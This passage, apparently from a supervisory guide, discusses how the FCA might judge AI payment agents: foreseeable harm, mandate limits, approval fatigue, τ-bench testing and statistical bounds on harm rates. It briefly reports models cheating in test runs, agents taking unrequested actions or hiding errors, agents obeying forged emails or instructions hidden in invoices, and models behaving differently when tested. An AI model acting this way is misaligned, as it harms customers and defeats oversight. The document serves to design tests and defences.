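Firms can reasonably reply that a bank may know forged emails sometimes fool agents without being able to predict that a particular email would get past its checks. If knowing about a kind of failure made every instance a breach, the duty would become a guarantee against all harm, which the guidance expressly rejects. The FCA also says it won't judge firms with hindsight.

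The FCA's examples of foreseeable harm are kinds of failure, such as products that perform poorly because nobody tested them in a range of market conditions. Courts have taken a similar approach to negligence. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in and was burned in the explosion that followed. The House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. The Consumer Duty is separate from negligence law, but the same reasoning suits it well. A firm that should have expected forged payment details can't excuse itself because the forgery came in an unusual format.

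Whether a harm counts as foreseeable then depends largely on how broadly the supervisor describes it. A description can be so broad that it covers everything ("the agent makes a mistake") or so narrow that it covers almost nothing ("the agent obeys this exact email"). A sensible description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. For example, "the agent pays a known landlord using new bank details that arrived by email" suggests that the firm should confirm any change of details with the customer.

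Whether a harm is foreseeable is also a separate question from whether the firm did enough about it. Suppose two banks each lose £900 of a customer's money to a forged email. The first had listed the risk and made its agent confirm changed payment details with the customer, but the fraudster had also tricked her into confirming them. The second had never considered the risk. The harm was foreseeable for both, but the second bank is much more likely to have breached the duty. Published incidents mostly help a supervisor decide which harms are foreseeable.

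Firms can also object that the published evidence comes from other settings. OpenAI's six September cases involved unreleased models in training and evaluation, and the example that Faisal gave from Gray Swan's tests concerned computer storage. This is a good reason not to apply the test rates to a firm's own product, but a weaker reason to ignore the behaviour. A firm whose model cheated in 8% of Gray Swan's runs should not conclude that it will mishandle 160,000 of its 2 million monthly actions, because the tests involved other tasks, not payments. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from reports that Anthropic published about its own models. Its compilers believe that most happened in real use, though they caution that many of the public accounts contain very little information. A firm can rule out some failures by showing that its agent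 lacks the necessary access. For example, an agent that can't upload files can't move them online, though it may still hide an error.

Firms may prefer suppliers that publish nothing about their models' failures, because they would then seem to have less to foresee. The objective test removes most of this advantage. Language models from different suppliers share many weaknesses, so a firm can learn about likely failures in its own model from those reported in others. The lack of a published record is also weak evidence that a model is safe, since OpenAI took months to find or disclose some of its most serious cases. The supervisor should expect a firm that picks a model with no published record to have done more of its own checking.

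Foreseeability depends on what a firm could have known at the time, so the date of each publication matters. If a payment went wrong in November 2026, OpenAI's September disclosures can count against the firm, but Gray Swan's rates can't. The firm's next product review should take those rates into account. If the firm then keeps a model that cheated in half of its test runs, the supervisor can ask it to explain why.

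## Judging the product's design

A firm can list the right harms and still build an agent that causes them. A supervisor can first check whether the list affected the design, when problems cost least to fix because no customer has yet lost money. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* similarly advises firms to build accountability, auditability and consumer protection into AI from the start.

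A supervisor who asks about design can easily end up designing the product herself. If she tells the example agent's firm that a £300 payment limit would be sensible, the firm will probably adopt it, and will point to her advice if customers are harmed. She can avoid this by asking why the firm chose a £500 limit, which leaves the decision with the firm. "Our competitors use £500" would be a weak answer. A much better one would be that most customers could lose £500 and still cover a week's essentials, and that the firm set a lower limit for those who couldn't.

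### What the firm should be able to explain

The firm should start with who the agent is for and how much it decides alone, because each answer limits the other. An agent that pays bills without asking may suit people with steady salaries and some savings, but it could be dangerous for someone who runs out of money before each payday. The firm could exclude such customers, give them a version that asks more often, or make the agent keep a minimum balance in their accounts. Any of these could be reasonable, but "all adults with a current account" is too broad a target market for a product with this much autonomy.

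The mandate needs to be precise enough for a computer to enforce. UK open banking has a model in the variable recurring payment, where a customer agrees once to let a company take payments of varying amounts. Her consent caps each payment and the total for each period, and she can withdraw it through either her bank or the company. An agent's mandate needs similar limits, plus some that a simple payment service doesn't, such as which emails the agent may act on and whether it may add a payee.

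Where the firm enforces these limits matters as much as what they are. It could write "never pay more than £1,000" into the model's instructions, or program its payment system to reject anything larger. A forged email might lead the model to ignore its instructions, but the payment system would still reject the payment. For each limit, a supervisor should therefore ask what would happen if the model tried to break it. If the firm can only answer that the model has been reliable so far, nothing outside the model enforces the limit.

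The firm's list of harms should already show which of the agent's actions can be reversed, and the design should reflect this. According to A&O Shearman, Mills favoured more automation for routine or easily reversed tasks and stronger controls for high-value actions. A firm can make its agent's mistakes more expensive by choosing a payment method that is easier to program but harder to reverse. If the agent pays a £120 energy bill by Direct Debit, the customer can get an immediate refund from her bank for a payment taken in error. If it pays by bank transfer, the money usually arrives within seconds, and her bank can only ask for it back.

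Customers also need a way to stop the agent. A stop button inside the chat is weak if the agent has to interpret the request, so the button should directly revoke the agent's permission to make payments. The firm must decide what happens to payments already in progress and how customers will learn which bills they now have to pay themselves. Customers may also need to speak to a person, for example when £900 leaves their account on a Saturday night, because the agent that sent the money won't be much help. The firm should be able to say who would answer the call and whether that person could freeze the agent.

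Finally, the supervisor can ask which alternatives the firm rejected. Suppose its designers decided against making the agent confirm every new payee. A note from before the launch might show that they tested confirmation with 200 customers, found that 30 gave up during sign-up, and added a one-day delay for new payees instead. The supervisor may disagree with the decision, but she can see that the firm weighed the harm. A note written after she asked for it would be much weaker evidence, so she should check the date. A small firm's notes can be short, as long as they cover the decisions that could hurt customers most.

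### The FCA's good and poor practice report

The main official source for comparing a firm's answers is the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement published on 19 October. At the start of the year, the House of Commons Treasury Committee had recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026. Firms had found it hard to apply the existing rules to AI in new situations, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

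The FCA drew its examples from talks with industry, its own supervisory work and its AI Lab, which includes AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox. It also asked firms for examples through an online survey, the AI Input Zone, which Ropes & Gray described before the report came out. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA detected failings at more than 200 companies, and quotes lawyers warning of tougher supervision and enforcement.

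This evidence is broad but not representative. Firms that volunteer for a testing programme or send in examples of their own work are probably more careful than average, while supervisors tend to look where they expect trouble. A supervisor can learn from the examples what good and bad practice look like, but not how common either is. A count of 200 firms also doesn't distinguish a missing document from a product that harms people.

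The FCA's report covers three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI* (Prickett, 2026) describes the report's message to firms as a focus on consumer outcomes and resilience. The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

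All three areas affect an agent's design. The pairs below are hypothetical and apply them to the example agent.

| Area | Good practice might be | Poor practice might be |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers | The agent keeps a larger minimum balance for customers whose pay varies | The agent treats all customers alike, and the firm waits for complaints |
| Governance and accountability | A named executive approves each new type of action, with written reasons | The technology team adds a new action as a routine software update |
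| Operational resilience | If the model fails, a simple program still pays rent and energy bills | The firm assumes that the supplier will restore the service before any bill is due |

The good and poor examples in each pair both help a supervisor, because firms seldom describe their own practice as poor. The firm in the bottom row might report that it has "a robust recovery arrangement with a leading provider". A supervisor who knows what the poor version looks like can ask what happens to the rent if the provider is down for two days.

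Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone concluded from the report that governance has to distinguish between uses of AI. In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, he argued that controls matter most where AI informs decisions with significant financial consequences for customers. This distinction also applies within a single agent. An agent that suggests a savings account and also pays the rent needs different controls for each task.

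Examples dealing directly with agents followed in late November. According to O'Hanlon, the FCA called consumer control vital and asked for clear limits. A supervisor should look for both, because a design can have one without the other. A customer who can't lower a firm's £500 cap on payments has a limit but little control. If she can stop the agent at any time but it can spend her whole balance before she notices, she has control but no useful limit.

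David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the October report shed little light on what the regulator expects (Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). This criticism is fair if a firm wants to know whether its own design is good enough, since an example at another firm rarely settles that. However, more detail would not have pleased everyone. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* shows that some of the trade body's members wanted illustrative, non-binding scenarios, while others wanted the FCA to clarify only where it had evidence of a defined problem.

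### What legal weight the examples carry

The examples are not rules, so a firm can't breach one. To act against the example agent's firm, the FCA would have to show that the firm broke a binding requirement, such as the rule on foreseeable harm. The FCA has published similar collections on other subjects, including how firms design products under the Consumer Duty. The NPA, the pawnbrokers' trade body, told its members that the FCA says its examples are there to help firms learn from each other.

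In practice, the examples will matter more than this suggests. Ropes & Gray expected them to influence the questions supervisors ask, and expected boards and compliance teams to refer to them. The FCA signalled at a meeting with Scottish firms that such examples may become a more important supervisory tool, according to SFE's *FCA Roundtable on AI and the Future of Financial Services*. Latham & Watkins advised clients to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations.

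The examples can also protect a firm. Under its published policy on penalties, the FCA won't act against behaviour that it considers in line with its guidance or supporting materials at the time. A firm would have a strong defence if it followed a good example closely in similar circumstances, but not if it copied a £500 limit from a bank with wealthy customers and applied it to people on low incomes.

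A firm that departs from an example of good practice hasn't necessarily done worse. If the example has customers confirm each new payee, and the firm instead delays payments to new payees by a day, the supervisor should ask whether the delay protects customers at least as well, rather than record a failing just because the confirmation is missing.

### Two designs for the example agent

Suppose the example agent's firm is choosing between two designs. Under the first, which corresponds to Mills's level 4, the customer confirms every payment and transfer. Under the second, the agent can move up to £250 at a time and £500 a week without her confirmation, but it first tells her what it plans to do and gives her 24 hours to cancel. Anything above either cap needs her confirmation. Assume this applies to 2 of her 20 monthly actions.

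The waiting period has to come before the money leaves the customer's account. UK payment rules generally don't let a customer revoke an order once her bank has received it, although she can cancel a payment scheduled for a later date until the end of the business day before that date. A cancellation window that opens after a bank transfer would only give her time to ask for the money back.

| Situation | Confirm every payment | Act within a cap, after 24 hours |
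|---|---|---|
| A forged email changes the bank details for £900 rent | She can stop it if the request shows that the details are new | The same, but this is one of 2 requests that month instead of 20 |
| A £150 transfer to savings would leave too little for the energy meter | She can stop it if she thinks of the meter | It goes ahead on Saturday unless she cancels |
| The agent splits a £1,400 garage bill to avoid a limit | She may notice several requests for one garage | It can pay at most £500 in a week without asking |
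| She doesn't look at her phone for a week | Her bills go unpaid | The agent pays her smaller bills, and also makes any mistakes |
| A £60 bill is due today | The agent pays as soon as she answers | The agent is too late unless she can waive the wait |

If the customer does nothing, a design that requires confirmation stops good payments as well as bad ones, while one with a cancellation window lets both through. Which failure is worse depends on the payment. A missed transfer to savings costs a few pence in interest, but a missed rent payment can put her in arrears.

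Confirmation is the more burdensome design for customers. If each request takes 15 seconds, a customer spends 5 minutes a month on work she bought the product to avoid. Unanswered requests are probably a bigger problem. If customers missed just 1% of the 2 million requests a month, 20,000 payments and transfers would be late. At the harm rate of one in 10,000 used earlier, the confirmations could prevent at most 200 harmful actions a month.

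The number of those 200 harmful actions that each design stops depends on how closely customers pay attention. Suppose that under the second design they catch 80% of harmful actions when the agent asks for confirmation, because it seldom asks, and 30% when it only notifies them. If harmful actions are spread evenly, 20 need confirmation and 180 don't. Customers would catch 16 of the first group and 54 of the second, or 70 in total. Confirming everything would do better only if customers caught more than 35% of harmful actions while answering 20 requests a month. These rates are invented, but a firm could measure its own by showing volunteers a month of realistic requests with a few planted errors.

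The caps in the second design also limit the damage to each customer, though not to the firm's customers as a whole. If one flaw affected every customer at once, a £500 weekly cap would still allow £50 million to go astray in a week. A firm that chose this design should therefore explain what would pause the agent for all customers.

Neither design handles the energy meter well, because both rely on the customer to see the danger in a routine transfer. A minimum balance of £200 would probably protect her better without requiring her to read anything. A firm that has compared only these two designs has missed this cheap alternative.

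### Why people approve without checking

People who keep answering the same question, and find that the answer is always yes, will start to say yes without reading. If one in 10,000 actions is harmful, a customer who confirms 20 actions a month would see a harmful one about once every 42 years. It would be sensible for her to approve everything out of habit, but her confirmation would then be nearly useless for stopping the harmful action.

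Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, which asks before it runs commands or changes files, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But an approval rate by itself is poor evidence of oversight, because a customer who checks every payment from a reliable agent and one who never checks would both approve nearly all of them.

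Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% among the most experienced. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced advance approval with watching and stepping in, which is closer to the example agent's second design. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people accept fewer approval requests. Its users are also mostly programmers watching a screen, whereas a bank's customers will be at work or asleep when their agent acts.

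Expertise helps people catch errors, but even experts miss many. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. The radiologists were doing the job they were trained for, in an experiment, with nothing else to attend to. A customer who confirms a payment on the bus is unlikely to do better, although checking a payee is easier than reading a scan.

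An approval request is more useful when it is rare and tells the customer something that the agent can't verify. A customer who owes her landlord £900 is likely to approve "Pay £900 to your landlord?" She has more reason to stop if the request says, "Your landlord's bank details changed yesterday, in an email. Have you spoken to him?" A firm that has only counted approvals doesn't know whether its main safeguard works. Its design evidence should include the exact wording of its requests, how many a typical customer receives, and how often people catch errors planted as a test.

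A firm may have good reasons to ask customers for approval often. New customers may want to see what the agent does before they trust it, and some will always prefer to decide for themselves. The firm could start with frequent requests and let each customer reduce them. But if the firm defends itself after a loss by saying that the customer pressed "confirm", the supervisor should ask whether the design gave the customer a realistic chance to notice the problem.

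### The 2018 review of automated investment services

The FCA has previously examined automated products that looked finished but had basic design defects. In May 2018 it published *Automated investment services – our expectations*, a review of ten firms in a young market. Seven managed customers' investments online at their own discretion, and three gave automated advice. Customers typically answered a questionnaire, and software matched them to a portfolio.

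The FCA found that many of the services that managed investments did not properly assess what customers knew about investing, what they wanted to achieve or how much they could afford to lose. Some disclosures left it unclear what kind of service customers were buying, and some firms compared their fees with competitors' in potentially misleading ways. The FCA also found weaknesses in how firms identified and supported vulnerable customers. It told firms that automated services had to meet the same standards as traditional ones.

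Firms could easily miss these defects because the software appeared to work. If a questionnaire has no question about expensive debts, the software still produces a portfolio, and the firm's records show a completed sale. A human adviser might have noticed the customer hesitate and asked another question. The customer doesn't know which question is missing, so she has no reason to complain. Markets had also mostly risen in the years before the review, so a customer who took too much risk would have seen a healthy return.

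A supervisor who looked only at the firms' policies, or only at complaints and returns, would probably have missed the defects too. She would have found many of them in an afternoon by completing the questionnaire as an unsuitable customer. To test the example agent the same way, she could sign up as a woman whose pay varies and who tops up her energy meter with cash, and note whether the product ever asks about these facts or detects them from the account. If it offers this customer the same mandate as one with a steady salary and £10,000 in savings, the firm should be able to explain why.

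## Judging the tests done before launch

Judging an agent takes many attempts, because it may pay one bill correctly and mishandle an identical one the next day. An online questionnaire is easier to judge, since anyone who fills it in once can see which questions are missing. The Consumer Duty sets no pass mark, so even if a firm sent the supervisor thousands of successful results, she would still have to work out how much harm they rule out.

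### How to test an agent

The firm first needs a copy of the product that can't move real money. For the example agent, the copy needs invented customers with balances, bills and emails, and working versions of the agent's payment tools. Testing the model alone isn't enough. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports the views of 67 respondents, not FCA policy. A few of them pointed out that firms often evaluate models one at a time, then chain them together in use.

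Each test then needs a customer, a goal and a correct end state. Suppose a customer has £1,100, owes £900 in rent tomorrow and has asked the agent to save whatever she can spare. The correct end state might be that the landlord has £900 and her savings haven't changed. Another AI model usually plays the customer, because paying people to hold thousands of conversations would be slow and expensive. When the conversation ends, a program compares the accounts with the correct end state. The agent fails if it tells the customer it has paid the rent but the money is still in her account.

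The firm runs each test several times, since one success may be luck. Its testers should also try to make the agent fail. They might forge an email from the landlord, hide an instruction in an invoice, or pose as a customer who falsely claims to have already approved a payment. The firm should record the results of these attacks separately from those of routine tests, because a fraudster who discovers a weakness that appears in only one routine conversation in 10,000 can use it on every customer he can reach.

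### How τ-bench scores a task

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method that many developers now use. The researchers worked at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, and wrote tasks for an imaginary shop and an imaginary airline. In one task, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves more money, but also wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the shop's database shows the return and no other change, and if its messages contain both figures.

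This scoring is fast and hard to dispute, because each task has only one correct outcome however the conversation goes. But Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent can break a rule and still pass, for example by processing the return before the customer has confirmed it. The example agent could also pay the right landlord without asking about his new bank details. A firm that checks only the final balances would count this as a success, so its tests should also check that the agent asked for every confirmation the design requires.

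Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. Testers run each task n times, calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, and average that share across tasks. If an agent succeeds in three of four runs of a task, its pass^1 for that task is 75%. Its pass^2 is 50%, because three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, and its pass^4 is zero.

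A supervisor should check that a report doesn't use pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, in place of pass^k. An agent that succeeds on 75% of runs, each independent of the others, has a pass@4 of 99.6% but only a 32% chance of succeeding on all four runs, which is its pass^4. Pass@k makes sense for a programmer who can generate four pieces of code and keep the one that works, but not for a customer whose agent makes payments, because the customer can't choose a better attempt after the agent has paid the wrong person.

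### Results on the banking tasks

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to an imaginary bank with τ-Banking, a set of 97 tasks. The agent has to find the bank's rules in 698 documents, and some of its tools appear only in those documents. On average, a task requires information from about 19 documents and between nine and ten tool calls. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to handle the requests in the right order. A program grades all but one of the tasks without an AI judge, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026).

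Scores have risen quickly since March 2026, as Sierra's *τ-knowledge* and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* show. Artificial Analysis tests models independently of their makers. Its set-up may differ from Sierra's, so the figures give only a rough trend.

| Tester and date | Leading model | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Sierra, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
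| Artificial Analysis, start of December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | Not reported |

The tasks behind these scores are deliberately complicated, while most of the example agent's work is routine, so the scores don't mean that it would get half its payments wrong. Leading models score above 80% on Sierra's older shop, airline and telecoms tasks, so a supplier that quotes "over 80% on τ-bench" may not have shown that its model can follow a bank's rules. Even a high score on τ-Banking would be evidence about the model rather than the firm's product, which the firm would still have to test.

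The pass^4 column is more useful because it shows the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds four times in a row. If GPT-5.5 had a 37.4% chance of success on every run of every task, it would do this on only about 2% of tasks. It did so on 20.6%, so it must handle some tasks reliably and fail others nearly every time. A firm that sees this pattern in its own results can remove the unreliable tasks from the agent's mandate. An overall average would hide them, so the supervisor should ask for results for each task.

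The failures can suggest new tests. Shi and colleagues attributed about 23% of them to inefficient searches and unwarranted assumptions, such as assuming that a customer who asked about referral bonuses meant credit cards. In about 4%, the agent accepted a customer's claim without checking it. One customer said the bank had approved her disputes, and many agents credited her account although the system showed the disputes were still under review. Sierra also found agents that took the right action and then another without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute while ordering a replacement card. Unauthorized actions like this could do real damage if the agent had access to a customer's savings.

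### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose the example agent completes 3,000 tests, one action in each, without causing any harm. If its true harm rate were 1 in 1,000 and the tests were independent, the chance of 3,000 clean results would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, n clean tests give an upper bound of about 3/n at the same confidence level. Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing such evidence, warns against concluding from zero cases that a treatment is harmless.

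Over 2 million actions a month, even a low bound leaves room for many harmful ones.

| Clean, independent tests | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful actions a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 |

The right-hand column shows the lowest monthly limit on harmful actions that the firm has statistical grounds to promise, not a forecast. An agent that passes 3,000 tests may harm nobody, but the firm has no statistical grounds for promising fewer than 2,000 harmful actions a month.

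Percentages can also make an agent sound safer than it is for each customer. If an agent gets 99.9% of its actions right and takes 240 actions a year for each customer, the chance that all 240 go well is only about 79%. About 21% of customers, or 21,000 people, would experience at least one error within a year. Many of these errors might be trivial, so the firm should calculate a separate figure for each kind of harm.

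A test run with some failures can still support a limit on the failure rate if it includes enough tests. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying automated systems, calculates that showing with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5% takes 45 tests with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. By the same method, the example agent's firm could support its bound of 1 in 1,000 with about 4,700 tests and one failure, or 6,300 tests and two. This works only if the firm leaves the agent unchanged, because fixing the fault creates a new version and the count has to start again.

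Tests work best for common harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that 299 clean tests are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100 with the usual 95% confidence. Kaur applied this kind of calculation to eight sets of AI safety tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A bank could probably afford the computing for 300,000 simulated payments, but it would struggle to write 300,000 scenarios that differ in ways that matter.

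Well-designed attacks can provide evidence about rare harms with fewer tests than routine testing. In an illustration by Kaur, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If such an attack fails, that one result provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean routine tests for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. These success rates are hypothetical, and a firm would have to measure its own. It could try its forged emails on a copy of the agent with the protections switched off. If the emails fail against that copy too, their failure against the finished product shows very little.

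Limits that the payment system enforces take much less work to test than the model's behaviour. To check a £1,000 limit, engineers can try transfers of £1,000 and £1,000.01, then see whether the agent can get around the limit by splitting a payment.

### Why the true harm rate may be higher

The 3/n bound depends on assumptions that the test results can't confirm. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on statistical certificates for AI agents, warns that audits don't test these assumptions and that people may misread a certificate as an unconditional safety claim. For an agent that handles money, at least three of the assumptions are doubtful.

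One assumption is that the tests are independent. A firm might reach 3,000 tests by running 100 scenarios 30 times each. If the agent either always passes or always fails a given scenario, the repeats add no information, and the firm effectively has 100 tests. Its bound would then be about 3 in 100, or 60,000 harmful actions a month instead of 2,000. Most firms will be somewhere between these extremes, since GPT-5.5's results on τ-Banking depended heavily, but not completely, on the task. A supervisor should ask how many different scenarios the firm used as well as how many times it ran them.

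Simulated customers are also easier to deal with than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out τ-bench's shop and airline tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o playing a customer. Simulators also tended to give all the relevant details at once. For example, a simulated customer might write, "Please pay my landlord, Mr Shah, £900 for December," while a real one might write "rent pls" and get annoyed when the agent asks how much.

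A simulator can follow its script closely and still behave unlike a person. Shi and colleagues had 194 τ-Banking conversations checked, and only four contained a mistake by the simulated customer serious enough to spoil the test. But they acknowledged that their simulated customers lacked much of the variety and ambiguity of real ones. Better instructions may not solve this. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to behave more like the people in their study, some habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

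*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulation overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's score by up to nine percentage points. A firm should therefore try more than one simulator, and Zhou and colleagues recommend repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. If the agent takes instructions by phone, the test also needs realistic sound. In Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks with clear audio but 26–38% with background noise, accents and interruptions.

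The remaining doubt is whether the grader is accurate. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged that the agent had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the conversations that τ-bench's program had passed, and that it had succeeded in 70.6% of those the program had failed. The people weren't always right, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the shop's rules forbid. The program's grades were sometimes wrong too, because some of the original tasks had the wrong answer marked as correct. Sierra has since corrected many of these tasks, and researchers at Princeton publish a separate leaderboard, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, that uses only a curated subset of the airline tasks.

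The most dangerous grading error when estimating a harm rate is missing a harmful action. If the example agent's grader detects only half of all harmful actions, 3,000 tests with no detected harm support an upper bound of 1 in 500, or 4,000 harmful actions a month. The firm can estimate how many harmful actions its grader misses by adding known harmful conversations to the tests and having people check a random sample of the conversations the grader passed.

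Finally, some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so good results may not carry over to real use.

### What to ask of a test report

These doubts don't make testing useless, but a supervisor can't rely on the number of passes alone. She should ask the firm six questions:

1. Which tests cover each harm on the firm's list?
2. How did the agent perform for vulnerable customers?
3. What were the pass marks, and when did the firm set them?
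4. Which tests did the agent fail, and what did the firm do about them?
5. Who ran the tests, and what did they stand to gain?
6. Which version did they test, and what has changed since?

The regulator should first check which harms the tests cover, because a large total can include few relevant tests. If only 10 of the firm's 3,000 clean tests included a forged email, those 10 results are consistent with an agent that obeys about one forged email in four. The firm should use the most tests and the hardest attacks for the worst harms, and report the number of tests for each harm. If it can't test a harm realistically, such as a customer spending a weekend without heating, it should say so and explain what else protects the customer.

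A total can hide harm to vulnerable customers in the same way. In the earlier example, 3,000 of the agent's 100,000 customers had irregular pay. If the firm spreads 3,000 tests evenly across its customers, only about 90 will involve this group. Drug-safety specialists apply the 3/n rule to subgroups as well as whole trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If all 90 tests are clean, the rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 30 on the rate of harmful actions in this group. The group accounts for 60,000 actions a month, so all 2,000 harmful actions that the tests failed to rule out could affect these 3,000 people. The firm would need 3,000 clean tests on this group alone to lower the bound to 1 in 1,000.

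Simulated customers may be least reliable for the groups that most need testing. When Seshadri and colleagues had real people use a shopping agent, it succeeded for 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among those aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The simulated results were also further from the real ones for AAVE speakers than for Standard American English speakers. The study used an older model, and its smallest group had only 22 people, so a UK bank shouldn't expect the same gaps, but it can't assume there are none. It could recruit customers with low incomes, limited English or little confidence with technology for its human tests.

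The pass mark for a test should depend on the harm an error would cause. Respondents to the FCA asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or firms needed 95%, and whether AI should match human performance or beat it. Across the example agent's 2 million monthly actions, 90% accuracy would allow 200,000 errors and 95% would allow 100,000. Either might be acceptable for sorting transactions into "food" and "travel", but not for paying rent. Matching a human clerk isn't enough either, because the agent handles far more payments than any clerk. The firm should choose and explain its own maximum error rates, perhaps 1 in 1,000 for a savings transfer that arrives a day late and 1 in 100,000 for a payment to the wrong person.

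The firm should also write down its pass marks before testing starts. Otherwise it can pick a mark that the agent has already met, or keep testing until it gets a good result. Suppose the agent's true harm rate is 1 in 1,000. A batch of 3,000 tests has about a 5% chance of showing no harm, but if the firm runs 20 batches, the chance that at least one shows no harm rises to about 64%. A report on that batch alone would be accurate but badly misleading. The supervisor should ask for the date of the test plan and the results of every batch, including abandoned ones.

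A firm can look at its test results as they arrive without distorting them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop testing. The firm sets a threshold in advance, then after each test updates an upper limit on the chance that the next one will reveal a new kind of failure. It can stop once the limit falls below the threshold, and the statistical guarantee holds however often it has checked the results. The method can also allow for imperfect automated graders and for test tasks that differ from real use. The limit covers only kinds of failure the firm has not yet seen, so a firm that has already watched its agent pay a fraudster still has to fix that problem.

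A supervisor will often learn more from the failures than from the passes. She should ask what happened in each serious case, whether the firm found the cause, and how it tested the fix. Suppose a forged email fooled the agent, and the firm re-tested the agent with only that email. The agent may now reject that email but accept one with different wording. New forgeries from a tester who hasn't seen the fix would be better evidence. If a report lists no failures, the tests may have been too easy. She shouldn't penalise a firm merely for finding more faults than its competitors, or firms will learn to test less thoroughly.

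Independence matters partly because testers can make honest mistakes that favour the product. In December 2025, the Princeton researchers who run *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard for the airline tasks, withdrew one agent's results because the examples that showed the agent how to do its job had included tasks from the test. A firm can reduce this risk by withholding some test scenarios from the people who build the agent. A large bank might also hire an outside tester, much as the FCA uses the testing company Advai in its AI Live Testing programme. An outside tester isn't fully independent if the firm pays it and decides which results to publish. For a small firm, a colleague who doesn't answer to the head of the product may be enough.

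Any test result applies only to the version the firm tested. Even a better model may behave differently in ways that matter to customers. Sierra found that GPT-5.5 averaged 9.1 searches per banking task, down from 19.4 for GPT-5.2, and had a higher success rate. It also found Claude Opus 4.6 more likely than its successor to take unrequested actions. If a firm tested its agent on the successor and its supplier switched the agent back to Opus 4.6 during an outage, the agent could make payments that customers hadn't requested, a problem that never appeared in the tests. Changes to the agent's instructions, tools or documents can have similar effects.

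Repeating 300,000 tests after every small change could delay urgent security fixes. The firm could instead keep a fixed set of scenarios for comparing versions, run the attacks and the tests for the worst harms first, and make the agent ask for approval more often until the rest are complete. It should add new scenarios each time, so its engineers don't end up building an agent that passes only the old ones. The firm can't do any of this if it doesn't know the model has changed, so the supervisor should compare the version number in the test report with the one in the agent's current log.

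## What sandboxes and live testing can show

An agent that passes every test on simulated customers may still mishandle real ones. A firm can check for this through live testing, which means trying the agent with a limited number of real customers and with regulatory support. Two of the FCA's three programmes for new products offer live testing, while the third uses synthetic data. If a firm says it "tested the agent with the FCA", its supervisor should ask which programme it used.

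### The FCA's three programmes

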